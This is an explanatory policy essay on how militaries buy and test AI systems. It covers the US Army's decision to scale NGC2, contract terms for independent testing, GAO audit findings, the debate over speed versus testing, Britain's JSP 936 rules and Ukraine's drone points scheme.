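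A buyer can use both developer trials and independent tests on the same product. The developers experiment for as long as they like, then declare a version ready. Independent testers then control the conditions and include every run in the results. Any change to the software creates a new version, whose results are counted separately. The buyer should keep records of the earlier failures because they suggest where to look for problems.

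### The decision to scale the Army's command system

On 29 July 2026, as its large exercise at Fort Irwin ended, the US Army announced that Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) was "ready to scale". It said that ten months of prototype work had ended and that deliveries to more units would start with the headquarters of I Corps later that year.

The independent evaluators at ATEC, the Army's test command, had no results to share at that point and were still working on them later. Army leaders may have seen early data in private, but the announcement mentions no findings from the evaluators. It credits NGC2 with letting soldiers attack more targets in less time, but gives no figures for speed, errors or reliability.

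Army leaders defended the decision mainly by citing the danger of delay. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough". Brent Ingraham, who heads Army acquisition, spoke of combining speed with "acceptable risk". NGC2 also replaces separate systems that share data poorly, so even a flawed version might be an improvement. The Army can deliver it to one formation at a time and replace suppliers that disappoint.

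These are good reasons for a limited next step, especially as the division's commander expected to spend the next year refining how his soldiers use the system. They are weaker reasons for declaring the whole product ready. A later report will help only if the Army can still change course. Swapping one NGC2 mapping application for another is fairly easy, but the data layer, which ATEC had never evaluated before, is much harder to replace once several divisions depend on it.

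The Army could have kept most of the speed by approving I Corps alone and making each later delivery depend on the evaluators' findings. It could have set minimums beforehand, such as the share of messages that must arrive under jamming or the share of enemy positions on the map that must be correct. A poor result in ATEC's report could then have stopped a delivery.

### Contract terms for a rigorous test

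Testers can do only what the contract allows. A supplier has a strong reason to open its records while it is competing for an order, but much less once it has been paid. The buyer therefore has to settle the terms of the test before choosing a supplier.

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers lists what they should try to get into a contract:

- The developer's training and validation data, and the computing environment in which it keeps its versions.
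- The models themselves, including their structure and learned parameters.
- The training method and its settings, in enough detail to check the developer's own performance claims.
- Documents on the safety of the system and the security of its software and hardware.
- Software that imitates parts of the system, and descriptions of how it connects to others.

The testers advise on these terms, but the programme manager has to make sure they get the data and the rights to use it. The manual also calls for short documents called model cards and data cards. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a data card describes how developers collected and labelled the data. These cards help testers plan, but a card written by the supplier is not an independent assessment.

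If testers have access to the training data and the model, they can check whether the data included any test pictures and replay recorded missions through the model. The government doesn't have to own the product for testers to have this access, and a contract can forbid them to copy the model or show it to a competitor.

Agencies that left out such terms have regretted it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives several examples from civilian and military purchases:

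| What the contract lacked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clear performance requirements | Officials on Maven could not hold early suppliers to their weekly deliverables |
| Rights to the outputs | The disaster agency FEMA could not share its damage assessments with state and federal partners |
| Testing after the award | FEMA could not require a supplier to test a tool for planning against natural hazards |

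FEMA used an existing contract for the planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. Users got the tool on time, but the contract limited the terms on AI that officials could add. Military buyers who use an existing contract to save time face the same limit.

The contract should also give the government access to the logs. If the supplier keeps the only record of what its model received and produced, the government can't investigate the supplier's mistakes without its help. The contract should specify what the system records, how long the logs must be kept and which outsiders may read them.

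A frozen version is harder to get, because agencies often buy AI as a service that the supplier runs and improves continuously. Under the manual, testers should find out when and how often a model is retrained, including during a test, and track its versions. A buyer could go further and forbid any change between the start of the test and the purchase decision, except for urgent security fixes. The supplier would have to announce each fix, and the testers would decide which runs to repeat. For updates after delivery, the contract could let the government keep using the old version until it has checked the new one.

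A contract can also make the manual's general triggers for new tests after delivery precise, and add expiry conditions for old evidence. It should specify who pays for the new tests. If the government pays for every re-test, the programme office will be tempted to call each update minor, but if the supplier pays, it may hold back useful updates. One compromise is to include a fixed number of re-tests in the price and charge the supplier for any made necessary by its own faults.

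Price can undermine a purchase decision based on test evidence. Officials working on the Army's XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with a small crew, told GAO about a proposal to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that helps with targeting. The total would have exceeded $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of at least about 1,700 vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal. A buyer who accepted such a fee might have little left for testing, and would keep paying it as long as the vehicles needed the software.

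Finally, the contract has to specify what happens if the system fails its tests. The buyer could withhold payment, demand a repair and a new test, accept the system for narrower uses, or cancel. Without this clause, the government may have to pay for the system even after testers prove it is bad.

### Two GAO reviews

GAO looked at 13 AI purchases in its April 2026 review. Four were made by the Pentagon, four by the Department of Homeland Security, three by the Department of Veterans Affairs and two by the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. It chose the cases for variety, so the findings don't show how common each problem is across the government.

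Officials at all the agencies had trouble finding technical experts, securing data rights, writing requirements, testing the systems and understanding what they would cost. They also said that normal purchasing was too slow for AI. The General Services Administration and the Maven programme both found a useful way to learn before spending much. Maven gave small contracts to several suppliers and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. This is the "test further" option, in which the buyer pays for information through the small contracts.

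None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, because their policies did not require it. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers after deciding that the improvement didn't justify the cost. The decision seems sound, but nobody recorded the lessons, even though the department had several related projects. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They didn't record the dwelling problem either, and the agency kept the supplier for another year.

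For military buyers, this means one programme may pay to discover a fault that another has already found. GAO recommended that the agencies collect and share their lessons, including good contract clauses, and all four agreed.

GAO published a second review on 14 October 2026, this time of how the Pentagon carries out its own policy on responsible AI. The auditors surveyed officials on ten projects, including target recognition and AI agents. Besides the uncertainty about monitoring in three of the projects, KJZZ reports two other results:

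- Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

Every weapon carries some risk, so the six teams that found risks aren't necessarily the worst, and the buyer should ask the other four whether they looked. The four projects with unaligned requirements are a clearer warning, because a supplier has no duty to deliver what the requirements leave out. The sample is small, the officials were describing their own projects, and some projects were at an early stage. GAO's director for the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules.

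Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks the Pentagon had planned to put the policy into practice were still incomplete in April 2026. The council where different parts of the department compare problems had resumed meeting but still had no charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed to write one and to address its staff shortage. However, officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

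### The case for speed and the case for independent testing

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. It calls for an "AI-first" force and sets new timelines for development. It also sets a 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models and provides for a board to waive testing rules. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

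There is a serious argument for buying an imperfect system early. If an army waits for a better one, an enemy that adopts AI sooner may kill soldiers whom a slightly flawed system would have saved. Ordinary purchasing is also very slow. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. Anduril likewise argues that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late.

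Former heads of DOT&E have argued that testing gets too much of the blame for delays. Michael Gilmore, who ran the office from 2009 to 2017, wrote in his annual reports that programmes usually ran late because tests had revealed real problems, and much less often because of the tests themselves. Without the tests, soldiers would have been left to discover those problems. He put the cost of operational testing at around 1% of a typical programme. Philip Coyle, who held the post from 1994 to 2001, criticised the decision to deploy interceptors against long-range missiles before they had passed realistic tests. Both men had spent years defending the office's work, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because the faults that cause these delays exist whether or not anyone tests for them.

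In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that makes this argument to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office oversaw 173 systems that year, which would be nearly four for each remaining person. The expected saving is smaller than the annual licence fees in the one proposal that the Army rejected for the XM-30.

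The two sides mostly disagree about how much harm waiting does. In the worked example, a test is worth $20 million or $30 million, depending on how likely the system is to be good. The buyer should skip the test if a delay would cost $100 million because troops are under attack and have no alternative, but should run it if the delay only postpones an improvement to office software. Hegseth's claim is about military AI in general, so it can't be right for both cases. Each waiver should include estimates of the harm from delay and the harm a bad system could do, and whoever signs it shouldn't gain from early delivery.

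The 30-day rule is especially hard to reconcile with a full operational test, since ATEC alone allows 60 days for writing its report. But a buyer can do a lot in 30 days if the tests are ready before the model arrives. The General Services Administration already runs leading models through a standard set of performance tests and compares new versions with old ones. The Pentagon could do this with secret military tasks and approve a new model for uses where people have time to check its work, such as summarising logistics reports. It should require longer trials before the model ranks targets.

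Owen Daniels, of the research centre CSET, told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He is mostly right, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle fails both legally and operationally. But safety and speed sometimes conflict, and officials who deny this will find it harder to defend a necessary delay.

### Britain's rules and Ukraine's combat points

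Britain relies more on rules that apply before a system enters service. The Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI that the ministry builds or buys, from planning to retirement, and its definition of AI includes the generative models that the American manual leaves out. Teams have to assess their project's ethical risks, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how it follows the rules. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a progress report from these officers.

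This makes it harder for a project to proceed with nobody in charge of its risks, which seems to have been a problem in several of the American cases. But JSP 936 is a directive for everything from office software to weapons, so it can't set a pass mark for each. A team could complete the risk assessment, appoint the right people and still have run too few trials to know how often its drone hits the wrong vehicle.

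Ukraine has gone furthest in letting the crews who use the products help choose which manufacturers get orders. Under the government's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units upload video of their strikes and receive points for each result that officials confirm. In 2025, a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace.

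Unlike test-range results, the scheme's results reflect this month's conditions and come from crews facing real jamming, a real enemy and real fear. A polished demonstration won't help a supplier for long if its drones keep missing. Crews can also switch products quickly, whereas a ministry may be tied to one supplier for years.

A buyer can't work out a drone's hit rate or cost per hit from confirmed hits alone, and also needs the number of launches and the price. Suppose crews launch 200 of one drone and confirm 40 hits, and launch 60 of another and confirm 30. The first has more hits, but it succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. The first may still be the better purchase. If it costs $500 and the second costs $2,000, each hit costs $2,500 with the first and $4,000 with the second.

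The video record has other gaps and biases. A drone that loses its link may leave no picture of where it came down, so some of the worst failures may go unrecorded. Skilled crews may prefer one product and make it look better than it is. Video of a strike doesn't always show who was inside the vehicle, and crews have little reason to submit strikes on the wrong target. Points can also distort the fighting, because a unit might chase a tank worth 40 points when a radio relay matters more to the battle. Video also doesn't capture the value of a system that improves a commander's understanding or prevents a bad attack, because there is no explosion to film.

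Buying by results works well for cheap drones that crews use in large numbers and can replace within weeks. It works badly for an air-defence system, because the first important failure may be shooting down a friendly aircraft. Even for drones, Ukraine would learn much more if crews recorded every launch, including the misses. Crews would probably stop recording misses if they lost points for them, so the government would do better to award a few points for a complete log.
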